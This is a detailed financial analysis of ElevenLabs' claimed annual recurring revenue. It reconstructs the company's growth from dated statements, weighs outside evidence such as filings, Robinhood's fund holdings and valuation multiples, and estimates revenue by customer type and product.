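The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has no official formula for ARR, but it has general guidance on performance metrics, published in the Federal Register in February 2020. The guidance covers the part of a listed company's filings where managers discuss its results.

When a company publishes a metric, the SEC generally expects it to define the metric clearly and say how it is calculated, explain why it is useful to investors, and describe how management uses it to run the business. The last expectation discourages metrics created only for publicity. In a footnote, the SEC says that published metrics should not deviate materially from the ones managers use.

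A company should also consider whether investors need to know about any estimates or assumptions behind the metric. For ARR, these would plausibly include how it treats pilots and contracts that have not started. Deloitte's *2.4 Certain Financial or Operating Metrics*, a guide for companies that file with the SEC, repeats these points and recommends clear labels.

If a company changes how it calculates a metric, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how much difference it made, and it may need to restate earlier figures on the new basis. Suppose ElevenLabs had excluded prepaid credits from its April figure and included them in July. Some of the apparent growth would then come from the new definition, and under this guidance a listed company would have to consider telling investors. The SEC also reminds companies to have effective internal controls over the data behind a metric,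 so that someone other than the chief executive can reproduce it.

Most of this guidance is phrased as what companies should consider, which leaves them a lot of discretion. None of it governs a number that the head of a private company mentions on a podcast. It would apply if ElevenLabs listed its shares in the United States, even if it also listed in Warsaw, because it covers foreign companies that file in the United States.

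Axios expected the paperwork for Anthropic's planned listing to give outsiders the company's correspondence with the SEC, in which it should have to justify reporting its cloud sales gross. No comparable document exists for ElevenLabs.

### Whether ARR is the right number to quote

The great advantage of ARR for a company like ElevenLabs is that it is up to date. By the estimate above, revenue for the year to June was about $360 million, but by then the company was already doing business at close to $600 million a year. Anyone who used only the lower number to decide how many support staff the company needs, or what its shares are worth, would go badly wrong. ARR also gives some reassurance that customers will stay, as Palazzolo says, because it is supposed to leave out one-off sales.

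That reassurance made more sense for subscription software, the business for which investors adopted ARR. The measure became trusted from the 2000s onwards, as software companies moved to selling subscriptions (Fortune, 2025). A customer with an annual subscription for 500 employees was a fairly safe source of next year's income. AI startups now use the same measure under intense pressure to grow. One venture capitalist told Fortune that companies feel pressure to go from nothing to $100 million in a record number of days. ARR has no standard definition and usually no outside audit, so a founder under that pressure can raise the figure by changing what goes into it. Ross McNairn, who runs the legal AI startup Wordsmith, told TechCrunch that venture capitalists complain to him of "choppy" standards.

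Mills argues, correctly, that investors in public markets will prefer actual revenue to measures better suited to early-stage startups. In the meantime, ARR is reasonably useful for following one company over time, as long as the company keeps its method constant, but much less useful for ranking ElevenLabs against a rival whose method may be different.

ARR is least suited to customers who pay by use. Multiplying a busy month by twelve assumes the whole year will be as busy, and a customer can cut its use in half without cancelling anything. At Anthropic, pay-by-use customers supplied about $3.8 billion of revenue in 2025 and subscriptions only $789 million, so most of that revenue was recurring only in a loose sense. ElevenLabs has a longer history of selling subscriptions, and its enterprise contracts can include committed fees. But its fastest recent growth, by its own account, has come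 from businesses deploying voice agents, for which it charges by the minute. A split of the $600 million into committed fees and variable use would settle much of the uncertainty, but ElevenLabs has not published one.

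## Rebuilding the growth and looking for outside evidence

ElevenLabs has not published its ARR month by month, but Staniszewski and the company have given enough dated figures since September 2025 to reconstruct most of its growth curve. Because nearly all of those figures come from ElevenLabs, the curve can show only how fast the company claims to be growing and whether its claims are consistent. Testing whether they are true requires outside evidence, and there is little of it.

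### The dated statements

On 8 September 2025 Staniszewski announced that ARR had reached $200 million. In an interview the same day he set a target of $300 million by the end of the year, according to TBPN Digest's *ElevenLabs hits $200M ARR and launches $100M tender offer at $6.6B valuation* (2025). The notes to *ElevenLabs CEO & Co-Founder, Mati Staniszewski* (2025), an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC, already contain the first two steps of the timeline he repeated in Paris.

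Two earlier figures came from unnamed sources rather than a company announcement. In October 2024, while ElevenLabs was raising money, the sources told TechCrunch that ARR had grown from $25 million at the end of 2023 to about $80 million. Techzine's *ElevenLabs, maker of AI voice tools, sparks widespread VC interest* repeated the figures and said the company had not responded.

Three reports cover early 2026. *ElevenLabs CEO says the voice AI startup crossed $330 million ARR* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Staniszewski's interview with Bloomberg, and *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue* (Gülen, 2026) reproduces the company's post about it. The March figure comes from *ElevenLabs lists BlackRock, Jamie Foxx and Longoria as new investors* (AIChief, 2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article.

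| Date of statement | Speaker | Wording | ARR and the date it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Unnamed sources, in Techzine | "about $80 million in recent months" | $80m, autumn 2024 |
| 8 September 2025 | Staniszewski, in the notes by 20VC | "20 months to hit $100M ARR. 10 months to hit $200M ARR" | $100m, about September 2024; $200m, by September 2025 |
| Mid-January 2026 | ElevenLabs, quoted by Gülen | "We closed 2025 at over $330M ARR" | Over $330m, end of 2025 |
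| April 2026 | Staniszewski, paraphrased by AIChief | "roughly $450 million" | $450m, end of March |
| 5 May 2026 | ElevenLabs | "We ended 2025 with $350 million in ARR" | $350m, end of 2025 |
| 5 May 2026 | ElevenLabs | "already surpassed $500 million ARR" | Over $500m, by the end of April |
| 8 July 2026 | Staniszewski, on stage in Paris | "now we are at 600" | $600m, no date given |
| Late September 2026 | Staniszewski, paraphrased in Polish by Wprost | ARR is "currently" $600 million | $600m, late September |
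| 25 November 2026 | One unnamed person, relayed by Stanciuc | "has reached $700M" | $700m, November |

The early part of the series is consistent with other known dates. If Staniszewski's 35-month timeline ended at the end of 2025, it began in late January 2023, which fits a first product released early that year. The company would then have reached $100 million at the end of September 2024 and $200 million at the end of July 2025, more than five weeks before he announced it.

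The 2024 leak fits too. To get from $25 million at the end of 2023 to $100 million nine months later, ARR had to grow by about 17% a month, and at that pace the step from $80 million to $100 million takes roughly six weeks. So the sources only need to have been quoting a number from the middle of August. This is a small point in the company's favour, since strangers to its publicity had described nearly the same curve eleven months before Staniszewski laid it out on 20VC. (They had presumably got the figure from the company's pitch to investors, so it isn't fully independent.)

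### Three figures for the end of 2025

ElevenLabs and its chief executive have put ARR at the end of 2025 at $300 million, at over $330 million and at $350 million.

The $300 million is the easiest figure to explain, because it was the target. In September, 20VC's notes discussed whether the company could reach it in five months, and Observer reported in February that it had beaten the goal by 10%. Staniszewski told Bloomberg in January that it had taken "five months to reach the current number", meaning $330 million. In Paris in July, he gave the same five months as the time taken to reach $300 million. He was listing the round hundreds the company had passed, and $300 million was the last it passed in 2025. Treating that as the closing figure would imply that ARR doubled in the first half of 2026, whereas the increase from $350 million to $600 million is about 70%.

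The other two are harder to reconcile, since both are the company's official number for the same day. A true figure of, say, $345 million would fit both "over $330M" and TechCrunch's wording in May, "nearly $350 million", but a company with $345 million would normally have said "over $340 million". Perhaps the count in mid-January was incomplete, since contracts from the last days of December could still have been missing. Or ElevenLabs may have started to include something it had previously left out. It has not explained the change.

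The starting figure changed between early February, when Observer was still using the lower one, and April. Staniszewski said in April that ElevenLabs had added $100 million in the first quarter and finished it at roughly $450 million, which implies a starting point of about $350 million. From the lower figure, the gain would have been $120 million. The revision makes 2025 look better and 2026 look worse, so it doesn't look like an attempt to inflate this year's growth.

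The better starting point for calculating growth in 2026 is $350 million, because ElevenLabs gave it in the same paragraph as the $500 million and presumably counted both in the same way. Sacra mixes the two versions, starting from $330 million at the end of 2025 and reaching roughly $450 million three months later. That implies $20 million more growth in the quarter than Staniszewski described.

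### When ARR passed $500 million

Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs adds BlackRock, Nvidia and Jamie Foxx to $550M+ Series D* (2026) reported that ARR had passed $500 million in the first quarter. The company had written "in the first four months of 2026", which the reporter seems to have changed to a quarter. Staniszewski's figure for the end of March was $50 million below that mark, which also suggests that ARR had not yet reached $500 million when the quarter ended.

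A month's difference in the date would change the pattern of growth for the whole year. If ARR had reached $500 million by 31 March, it would have grown by 12.6% a month in the first quarter and then by only 5.8% a month until the Paris interview. With the company's own date, growth was nearly steady from January to July.

A less precise figure from the same months casts less doubt on the company's figures. The description of a 2026 Sequoia Capital event video credits ElevenLabs with just over 400 people and over $400 million in revenue. The company reported 530 staff by 5 May, so whoever wrote the description was probably using old information.

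### How fast ARR grew

Net new ARR is the change in ARR over a period, or new and expanded business minus cancellations and reductions. A company that wins $45 million of business in a month and loses $8 million has the same net new ARR as one that wins $37 million and loses none. ElevenLabs has published only its total ARR, so readers can calculate the net change but not how much business it won or lost.

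Compound monthly growth is the constant monthly percentage increase that would take ARR from the first figure to the last. For January to April 2026, the calculation is (500 ÷ 350)^(1/4) − 1, or 9.3%. The table shows both measures for each period between dated figures. ElevenLabs did not make these calculations.

| Period | ARR, start to end | Months | Net new ARR per month | Compound monthly growth |
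|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to July 2025 | $100m to $200m | 10 | $10m | 7.2% |
| August to December 2025 | $200m to $350m | 5 | $30m | 11.8% |
| January to April 2026 | $350m to $500m | 4 | $37.5m | 9.3% |
| 30 April to 8 July 2026 | $500m to $600m | 2.3 | $44m | 8.4% |
| 8 July to November 2026 | $600m to $700m | 4 to 4.6 | $22m to $25m | 3.4% to 3.9% |

The last row gives a range because nobody has said what day ARR reached $700 million. The higher rates assume early November, and the lower ones assume 25 November, when Bloomberg published the figure.

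From the autumn of 2025 to July 2026, ElevenLabs added more annual recurring revenue (ARR) each month while its percentage growth slowly fell, which is normal for a growing company. After July both measures dropped, and net new ARR fell by almost half.

These rates are very inexact. "Over $500 million" might mean $501 million or $520 million, and "600" on a stage might mean any figure that rounds to it. If ARR went from $520 million at the end of April to $550 million on 8 July, it grew 2.5% a month, but if it went from $500 million to $650 million, it grew more than 12% a month. Both cases are compatible with what Staniszewski and the company said, so the 8.4% in the table is little more than a midpoint.

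The same doubt matters less over longer periods with larger changes. If ARR at the end of April was $520 million rather than $500 million, the monthly growth rate for January to April rises only from 9.3% to 10.4%. The dates also matter. If ARR reached $600 million on 30 June, in line with Sacra's unsourced date, it grew by about $50 million in each of May and June, or 9.5% a month, and growth then slowed a little more sharply.

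### The unchanged figure in September

If ARR had been exactly $600 million on 8 July and had kept growing by 8.4% a month, it would have been around $735 million by late September. Staniszewski said $600 million, and even the leaked figure for November is below $735 million. The July figure, the growth rate and the later figures therefore cannot all be right.

Rounding in both interviews is still the most likely explanation, because it requires no unusual event. If ARR grew 5% a month from $500 million at the end of April, it would have been about $560 million on the day of the Paris interview, about $630 million in late September and $700 million by 25 November. On this reading, ElevenLabs grew steadily all summer, though more slowly than in the spring, and the number Staniszewski gave in Paris was about 7% too high, which is well within the normal range of rounding on a podcast.

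If instead the July figure was accurate and growth nearly stopped for eleven weeks, ElevenLabs would have had to add $100 million in the two months to late November, faster than it had ever grown in dollar terms. One or two very large contracts could explain that, but nobody has reported any. If he was only repeating an old number, the September figure contains no new information.

The November figure means that growth slowed, however one interprets the September figure. Growth averaged 5% a month from the end of April to 25 November, compared with 9.3% in the first four months of the year. At the earlier pace, ARR would have reached about $920 million by 25 November, and the November figure is too far below that for rounding to explain the difference.

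The $700 million figure is the weak point because it still rests on Bloomberg's one unnamed source. *ElevenLabs celuje w wycenę 33 mld USD* (Stasiuk, 2026), published in the Polish business daily Puls Biznesu the day after Bloomberg's article, puts current ARR at about $700 million. It credits Bloomberg but does not mention the single source. Sacra lists the same amount for the same month as its own estimate, without citing a source. Unless Sacra has separate information, which it does not claim, all these reports depend on one person.

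That person was talking about a company in early negotiations over the price of its shares. People close to such talks more often have a reason to leak a flattering number than a disappointing one. If the leak is wrong, growth since July may therefore have been even slower, although a figure that was already a few weeks old would understate growth.

### What company filings contain

ElevenLabs was founded in London and keeps one of its headquarters there, so a sceptic would first check the British company register. Endole's *Eleven Labs Ltd*, a page of data from that register, shows that the company's accounts for 2024 listed 22 employees at the end of the year, up from one, total assets of £1.31 million and £629,000 in the bank. Endole marks the company's turnover as unreported.

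Elsewhere on the page, Endole classes the company as "micro", with turnover under £1 million. That label is only a size category and isn't evidence that the company's claim of nine-figure revenue is fraudulent. British law lets small companies keep their profit and loss account off the public register, so the missing turnover is routine.

These accounts can't establish ElevenLabs' total revenue. ElevenLabs raised $80 million in January 2024, according to Sacra, but its British company, Eleven Labs Ltd, ended that year with well under £1 million in cash. The investors' money was held elsewhere, and the customers' money very probably was too. Eleven Labs Ltd has a single shareholder and looks like a subsidiary that employs the London staff.

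The British company's accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026. They should show how much the London office has grown, but not group revenue, unless ElevenLabs has begun to sell through that company. A Polish subsidiary's accounts would be similarly limited, since the Warsaw office had only about 60 people in June.

Outside investors buy shares in Eleven Labs Inc., a private American company, and such companies do not have to publish accounts. When they sell shares privately, they normally file a short notice, Form D, with the SEC. The form asks for a revenue range, but the company may decline to answer, and the top category, "over $100 million", would cover both $200 million and $600 million.

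### Robinhood's shares

The closest thing to an independent filing comes from Robinhood, the American brokerage, which runs a publicly traded fund that lets ordinary investors invest in private companies. The fund must publish its holdings. In March, Robinhood (2026) announced that it had bought about $20 million of ElevenLabs shares directly from the company on the 12th.

The fund's annual report (Robinhood, 2026) lists 369,156 Series D-1 preferred shares at a cost of $19,999,971, or $54.18 each. If that was the price behind the $11 billion valuation, ElevenLabs had about 203 million shares and the fund owned a little under 0.2% of them. The filing confirms that a regulated fund paid this price, but it does not include ElevenLabs' revenue, and the auditor examined the fund's accounts rather than the company's.

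The fund's later valuations don't seem to provide a running check on ElevenLabs' growth. Robinhood's *Q2 '26 Market Insights* (2026) still lists the holding at $20 million on 30 June, exactly what the fund had paid, although ARR had grown by more than a third since the purchase, by the company's figures. Over the same period, the fund had raised its valuations of other holdings well above cost, including the payments companies Ramp and Airwallex.

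This doesn't mean Robinhood disbelieved the growth. ElevenLabs shares did not sell at a higher price until September, and cautious valuers often wait for such a sale. Robinhood sets the value itself using what accountants call unobservable inputs, which are assumptions for which no market price exists. At the September price, the same shares would be worth about $40 million. If the fund raises its valuation to match, it will be copying what other investors paid, so the higher value would not be further evidence of the revenue.

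Robinhood also published its reasons for buying in *Investment Thesis ElevenLabs* (2026). The document praises the technology, which people consulted during due diligence "consistently" called the best in voice AI. It also describes ElevenLabs' shift towards large customers. This public summary gives no revenue figure, but Robinhood says the detailed memorandum behind its decision is longer, and that memorandum may well include numbers.

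### What the share price implies

The other outside evidence is the valuation investors have been willing to pay. Dividing that valuation by ARR gives a multiple, which is the valuation per dollar of ARR.

Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026) reported the February round, in which Sequoia led a $500 million investment and one of its partners, Andrew Reed, joined the board. The September price comes from a tender offer in which staff and existing investors sold $300 million of their shares, according to Dina's *Let our people share in some of the value* (2026). Dina also gives the price of an earlier tender, in September 2025. The November price was under early discussion for a round in the first quarter of 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources.

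| Date | Valuation | Nearest ARR figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, tender offer | $6.6bn | $200m | 33 |
| February 2026, funding round | $11bn | $350m, end of 2025 | 31 |
| September 2026, tender offer | $22bn | $600m | 37 |
| November 2026, early talks | $33bn | $700m, unconfirmed | 47 |

Using ARR of $330 million for the end of 2025, the February multiple is 33, the same as in September 2025. Investors paid roughly a fixed price per dollar of ARR until early 2026, then somewhat more, and would pay 50% more if the current talks succeed. Based on the same leaked figure, growth had meanwhile slowed, so a buyer who cared only about recent revenue growth would have paid less per dollar of ARR.

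Several things could explain the rise. Stanciuc suggests that Anthropic's stock-market debut, which raised $107.3 billion and made its early backers very rich, may have made investors more eager to invest. They may also value income from large companies more than income from hobbyists. And the $33 billion price is still in early talks, so the parties may not agree on it.

A price of 37 times ARR is high but not extraordinary for this market. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, was valued at $4 billion in January, about 29 times its revenue of roughly $140 million. France's Mistral was valued at €21 billion in September, more than 50 times the $400 million in revenue it had passed early in the year, though an up-to-date revenue figure would lower that multiple.

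ElevenLabs also likes its valuations to be multiples of 11. Its valuation has gone from $1.1 billion to $3.3 billion, $6.6 billion, $11 billion and $22 billion, and the company is now discussing $33 billion. A valuation adjusted to suit the company's name is not a precise measure of its revenue.

The valuation gives only a rough estimate of ARR. Over fourteen months the multiple has ranged from 31 to 47, so the $22 billion valuation implies an ARR anywhere from about $470 million to $700 million. Even this range overstates how well the valuation tests the reported figure, because the multiples were calculated from ElevenLabs' own ARR figures. If the true figures had been lower, investors would have been paying higher multiples without knowing it, and the valuation would be the same.

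The timing of the September deal also limits its value as evidence for the Paris figure. The $22 billion price that Stan reported was under discussion before Staniszewski went on stage, so buyers did not calculate it from the revenue figure he gave there. But they had nearly three months to examine the company after the price first came up, and they completed the deal without lowering it.

The $300 million in ElevenLabs shares sold in September was about 1.4% of the company at that valuation, which applies the price of those shares to the other 98.6%.

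### What investors may have seen

Who bought the shares is better evidence than the price they paid. According to ElevenLabs (2026), Wellington and T. Rowe Price, two large American asset managers, led the September tender, and the first-time investors included Goldman Sachs, Singapore's state investor GIC and a Canadian teachers' pension fund. Firms like these normally ask for monthly revenue, a list of the largest customers with their contracts, cancellation rates and any audited accounts. With those, an analyst can rebuild ARR in an afternoon and see how much of it depends on generous counting.

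Wellington's purchase is the most persuasive. It had first invested by May, when ElevenLabs announced $500 million, and it returned in September to lead a deal at twice the price. By then it had owned shares for several months and had a chance to compare what the company told it in the spring with what happened in the summer. Sequoia is better informed because it has a partner on the board, but it has owned shares for much longer and gains whenever their value goes up. Small shareholders may see far less, since a fund with a fifth of one percent has little power to demand information.

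None of these firms has published what it saw or vouched for the $600 million, and confidentiality agreements would usually prevent them from doing so. They may also have seen a looser definition of ARR than an outsider would like and invested anyway, because an investor who knows how the figure was calculated can adjust for it. Their investment makes it very unlikely that ElevenLabs invented its revenue. It is weaker evidence on whether a strict count in July would have come to $600 million or $540 million.

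Outsiders may get the same information eventually. On 8 September ElevenLabs hired Ethan Tandowsky from the Dutch payments company Adyen as its finance chief, to expand its financial systems. He had helped with Adyen's stock-market listing in 2018. Later that month Staniszewski told the news site Sifted that he wanted ElevenLabs to be ready for a listing within two to two and a half years, Dina reported. A prospectus for American investors normally includes two or three years of audited accounts, so one filed in 2028 could include the revenue that ElevenLabs recognised in 2026.

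## Which customers and products bring in the money

In Paris, Staniszewski credited much of ElevenLabs' recent growth to large organisations. In May, ElevenLabs' *500M ARR and new investors* also attributed the year's growth to enterprises, which were using voice agents for support, sales, hiring and marketing. Going by the company's figures, large organisations seem to have supplied most of the new revenue. There is less evidence that they spent the money on voice agents, because ElevenLabs doesn't publish revenue for individual products.

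### How much large organisations added

On 8 September 2026, ElevenLabs said that large organisations accounted for 55% of its revenue, up from 40% a year earlier. Applying those shares to the nearest ARR figures gives a rough split.

| Estimated ARR | September 2025 | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisations | $80m (40%) | $330m (55%) | $250m |
| Everyone else | $120m (60%) | $270m (45%) | $150m |
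| Total | $200m | $600m | $400m |

ElevenLabs did not publish these dollar amounts. They are calculated from shares of revenue and rounded ARR totals, so each could easily be off by $20 million or more. Even so, large organisations seem to have supplied about five-eighths of the growth. The rest of the business also more than doubled, to $270 million, which would make it bigger than the whole company was a year earlier.

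The 55% figure appears in three company announcements from that September. In the first, ElevenLabs (2026) said it had hired Ashley Kramer, who had led enterprise sales at OpenAI, as chief revenue officer. Staniszewski said in the same announcement that most of the company's business now came from large companies.

The 40% is less certain. In an interview in September 2025, Staniszewski described a split of roughly 50-50, according to TBPN Digest. He may have been rounding, or dividing the business by product, since the summary contrasts a self-serve creative platform with an enterprise agents platform. In a product split, a three-person startup that builds a voice agent would count towards agents even though it isn't a large organisation. If large organisations started at 50%, their ARR rose from $100 million to $330 million, and that increase is still more than half of the growth.

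TestDevLab's *ElevenLabs Surpasses $330 Million in Revenue as Voice AI Demand Surges*, relaying Staniszewski's January interview with Bloomberg, says the company was "approaching" a 50-50 split and that enterprise revenue had grown by more than 200% in a year. That fits a climb from 40% to 55% better than the company having already reached half in September. If large organisations supplied at most half of the $350 million in ARR at the end of 2025, they accounted for at most $175 million, and they added at least $155 million of the $250 million that followed in 2026. By the company's own numbers, what Staniszewski said in Paris was right.

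Some of the shift may come from existing customers changing category. When a startup outgrows the $990 plan and negotiates a contract, its revenue moves out of self-serve. ElevenLabs hasn't said where it draws the line between categories, and its announcements attribute the same 55% sometimes to "large organizations" and sometimes to "enterprise customers".

### What the agents do for Klarna, Revolut and Deutsche Telekom

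In February, Staniszewski told Business Standard that the largest use of ElevenLabs' voice technology over the previous six months had been first-line customer care, which means handling large numbers of simple calls. He named several Indian customers, including the online marketplace Meesho and IDFC Bank. The most detailed accounts of this kind of work are about three European companies. Most of the reported results come from ElevenLabs' marketing pages, where they appear with praise from the customers' managers.

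When customers of the Swedish payments company Klarna phone for support in the United States, an ElevenLabs agent answers first. It explains products and payment status, collects details, and passes the caller to a person if the matter is complicated or sensitive. ElevenLabs' *Klarna reduces Time to Resolution by 10X with ElevenAgents* reports resolutions "up to 10x faster" for the queries the agent handles, but this is the best case, and the agent mostly gets easy questions. According to the same page, the agent is available to all 35 million of Klarna's US customers. ElevenLabs earns money from the minutes customers spend on the phone, however, and neither company has disclosed that number.

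The financial app Revolut uses an ElevenLabs agent as its first line of phone support in the UK and Europe, covering more than 4 million of its 70 million customers in over 30 languages. The agent looks up the caller's account, answers questions about it and, where possible, handles disputed card payments from start to finish. Revolut first built its own prototypes, but turning them into a finished system was a much bigger job, so it tested outside suppliers against one another. One of its product managers said ElevenLabs had the best voices and the shortest delays. That is better evidence of quality than most testimonials, because Revolut had compared ElevenLabs directly with its competitors.

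Revolut's headline result is harder to interpret. The agent resolves cases in under five minutes, and ElevenLabs says the previous average was at least eight times as long. It also says the comparison includes time spent in queues and does not account for how difficult the cases were. Suppose a customer used to wait 35 minutes and then got an answer from a person in five. An agent that picks up at once and also takes five minutes would make the customer much happier, but it would be "8x faster" without solving the problem any more quickly. ElevenLabs also reports that 99.7% of the agent's calls "go through successfully", which seems to measure whether the call worked technically rather than whether the caller got what they wanted.

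Deutsche Telekom's product chief, Jonathan Abrahamson, was more candid at an ElevenLabs event in early 2026. According to GoTranscript's *How Deutsche Telekom Scales AI Voice Agents in CX (Full Transcript)*, he called the company's agent good but "not yet great", because customers did not yet prefer it to a human. Only about 11% of Telekom's customer contacts came through digital channels and the rest were by voice, so the potential volume is large. To prepare, Telekom had to write more than 15,000 procedures in a format that software could follow, because its instructions for human staff were scattered across training manuals, online portals and weekly emails from team leaders, and some had never been written down. A large customer can therefore sign up with ElevenLabs long before its calls bring in much money.

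Abrahamson said Telekom's measures include the share of calls the agent completes alone, how often it invents answers and how many callers refuse to talk to a bot, but he gave no results. ElevenLabs later said that more callers have given the agent a chance since the launch, also without giving a number. The Decoder's *Deutsche Telekom puts Elevenlabs AI on the phone to handle customer calls* mentions an agent that resolves about 80% of queries, but that figure comes from ElevenLabs' internal data and refers to questions about documentation. The agent seems to be ElevenLabs' own help desk.

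Deutsche Telekom buys more than call-centre software from ElevenLabs. Its app can turn text into podcasts, and in March it unveiled an assistant, built with ElevenLabs, that runs inside its network and translates and summarises phone calls. Telekom says the assistant processes speech only after a customer switches it on. Telekom is also a shareholder. It invested in an earlier funding round, and Music Business Worldwide lists its investment arm among the backers announced this May, together with Nvidia, the bank Santander and the Dutch telecoms company KPN. Because Telekom benefits when ElevenLabs looks successful, its praise is less reliable and its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a company with no stake.

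Enterprise revenue also comes from large customers that use the technology for work other than support calls. TBPN Digest's *ElevenLabs raises $500M Series D at $11B valuation, hits $330M ARR* (2026) reports that Square and Deliveroo use agents to call restaurants and train new riders. The games company Epic used ElevenLabs to let Fortnite players talk to Darth Vader.

### Whether people are franker with a machine

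According to TNW, Staniszewski said in Paris that ElevenLabs works with Revolut and Klarna on payment reminders, and that people who have fallen behind are often more honest with an AI than with a person because they feel less ashamed. If he is right, lenders have a reason to buy voice agents beyond saving on staff. But ElevenLabs doesn't mention payment reminders on its pages about the two customers. In September it said that people share far more about their problems with the voice agents it uses in its own business, but it gave no figures.

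Independent research offers some support. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), an on-screen character interviewed people about their health. Participants who believed software controlled the character were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person controlled it.

A lender, though, wants repayment more than honesty. *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who chased late loan payments and found the AI callers substantially less effective. The researchers suspect that people feel less bound by a promise made to a machine. The AI callers in the study used older technology than ElevenLabs now sells, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, both findings can be true, because someone may admit to a machine that they have lost their job and then feel no pressure to pay.

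### What the usage figures imply about revenue

In late November 2026, ElevenLabs listed voice-agent calls at 8 cents a minute. Every monthly plan from $6 to $990 works out at that rate, and paying a year in advance cuts it by about a sixth. Calls above a plan's limit on simultaneous conversations cost 16 cents a minute, and text messages cost 0.3 cents each. Enterprise customers get "significant discounts at scale", but the company doesn't publish them.

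Other products have very different prices, which ElevenLabs lists separately. The last column of the table is calculated from those prices and the price of agent calls.

| Product | List price | Use needed for $100m a year |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-agent calls | $0.08 a minute | 1.25 billion minutes |
| Text-to-speech, most expressive model | $0.08 per 1,000 characters, about a minute of audio | 1.25 trillion characters |
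| Text-to-speech, fast models | $0.04 per 1,000 characters | 2.5 trillion characters |
| Transcription of recordings | $0.20 an hour | 500 million hours |
| Music | $0.15 a minute | 667 million minutes |
| Dubbing, newest model | $2.20 a minute | 45 million minutes |

The 1.25 billion minutes come to about 24 million a week. ElevenLabs said in September that its agents handled more than 15 million conversations a week. At list price, those conversations would bring in $100 million a year if they averaged 1.6 minutes.

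The company hasn't published the average length of a conversation. Three minutes seems reasonable, since Revolut's cases take under five and some callers hang up at once. If the average is three minutes, the conversations would be worth about $187 million a year at list price, or $94 million if the typical customer paid half. Text chats would lower the total, because a ten-message chat costs 3 cents and a three-minute call costs 24. Fees for outside language models would raise it, if ElevenLabs counts them as revenue.

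ElevenLabs said that between February and the end of September, weekly conversations tripled and ElevenAgents' ARR "increased more than 3x". Revenue per conversation therefore held up, although ElevenLabs had cut the self-serve price from 10 cents a minute to 8 in May, as Mulliner reported. Total ARR was probably about $390 million in early February, so the company added about $210 million in reaching $600 million. If agents supplied all of that increase and their ARR tripled, it rose from $105 million to $315 million. That is a rough ceiling, because agents' ARR could be higher only if revenue from the other products shrank.

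Voice agents probably bring in between $90 million and $315 million a year, and the call estimates point to the lower half of that range. On those estimates, the growth in conversations since February added $62 million to $125 million of ARR, or 30% to 60% of the company's total increase. ElevenLabs' wording in September, that agents were driving "much of" its growth, is easier to defend than its unqualified statement in May.

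In January, as Mehta reported, ElevenLabs wrote on X that enterprises had deployed its technology to handle more than 50,000 calls a month. That cannot be a total for the platform, because in September 2025 the company said that customers' agents had already handled over 33 million conversations that year, or about 4 million a month. Comparing the January figure with 15 million conversations a week, which is about 65 million a month, would give a 1,300-fold increase and greatly overstate the growth.

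Gülen read the 50,000 as a total for Fortune 500 companies. They would then have accounted for little more than 1% of the traffic, which is hard to believe when large organisations supplied nearly half of revenue. MENA Startup Digest's *AI Voice Startup ElevenLabs Achieves $330 Million Annual Recurring Revenue* took the figure to mean that some individual clients handled that many each, which seems the most likely reading. A "conversation" may also be a text chat rather than a call.

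A client with 50,000 three-minute calls a month would pay $12,000 at list price, or $144,000 a year, and it would take about 700 such clients to produce $100 million. Most agents handle far fewer calls. ElevenLabs says it has launched 10 million agents, so 15 million conversations a week works out to an average of 1.5 per agent, and many of them must be experiments that nobody calls.

### Creators, developers and voice actors

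The $270 million estimated for everyone else comes from a much larger number of small payments. The creative platform had several million monthly active users in September 2025, according to TBPN Digest. A million people on the $22-a-month Creator plan would pay $264 million a year, so the estimate is believable, but most users must be on the free plan or a very cheap one. Promotions also reduce the total. In late November 2026, ElevenLabs offered the first year of the Creator plan for $99 instead of $220.

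Developers who use the API have seen steeper price cuts than agent customers. On the Creator plan, 1,000 characters from the fast Flash voice model cost 11 cents before May, 5 cents afterwards and 4 cents by November. ElevenLabs now has to sell a developer almost three times as much speech to earn the same revenue. It also gives startups a year of free use, up to 33 million characters, which would cost about $2,600 at the higher text-to-speech price. Those startups add to the usage figures long before they add to ARR, and some will never add to ARR at all.

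ElevenLabs' newer music product competes with the song generators Suno and Udio. A three-minute song costs 45 cents at list price, so earning $10 million a year would take about 22 million songs. That volume is possible on a consumer platform, but ElevenLabs has not published its music revenue.

The voice marketplace is better documented, although the figures cover what ElevenLabs pays out, not its revenue. Staniszewski said in Paris that the company had paid voice actors more than $22 million by July 2026. Stripe's *Behind the scenes* put the total at just over $4 million when ElevenLabs was worth about $3 billion. The growth suggests that customers use the licensed voices. In India, where about 1,500 professional voices were available in February, contributors had received $1 million.

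Stripe also reported that some top earners made more than $10,000 a month. There cannot have been many, because 34 people earning $120,000 a year would have used up the entire $4 million. ElevenLabs hasn't published the share of revenue it pays to voice actors, so marketplace sales can't be calculated from the payouts.

### What ElevenLabs has not disclosed

ElevenLabs has not published revenue by product, the number of its enterprise customers or the share that comes from the biggest ones. The $330 million could come from 2,000 organisations paying $165,000 each, or from ten paying $20 million each and many small contracts. In September the company said that five of the world's ten largest technology companies used its software in daily operations, along with five of the ten largest insurers and four of the ten largest telecoms companies. It didn't say what any of the 14 paid, and one of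 them could be using the software only for a single department's training videos.

ElevenLabs also hasn't disclosed how many customers cancel or how long its contracts last. Cancellations matter especially in the self-serve business, where the $270 million from monthly plans and prepaid credits could include revenue from many people who sign up, make one audiobook and leave.

American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of revenue. At ElevenLabs, such a customer would pay about $60 million or more a year. The company is private, so it doesn't have to say whether it has one.

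## What it costs to earn the revenue

ElevenLabs has published no margin, profit or loss for 2026, so outsiders don't know how much of the $600 million it keeps. Staniszewski has described most of the main costs in interviews, and a few of them can be roughly estimated.

Running a model for a paying customer is a direct cost, so it lowers gross margin. Training the next model, labelling recordings and paying salespeople usually count as operating costs, which reduce profit but not gross margin. A company can therefore have a high gross margin and still lose money.

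### Computing for its own models

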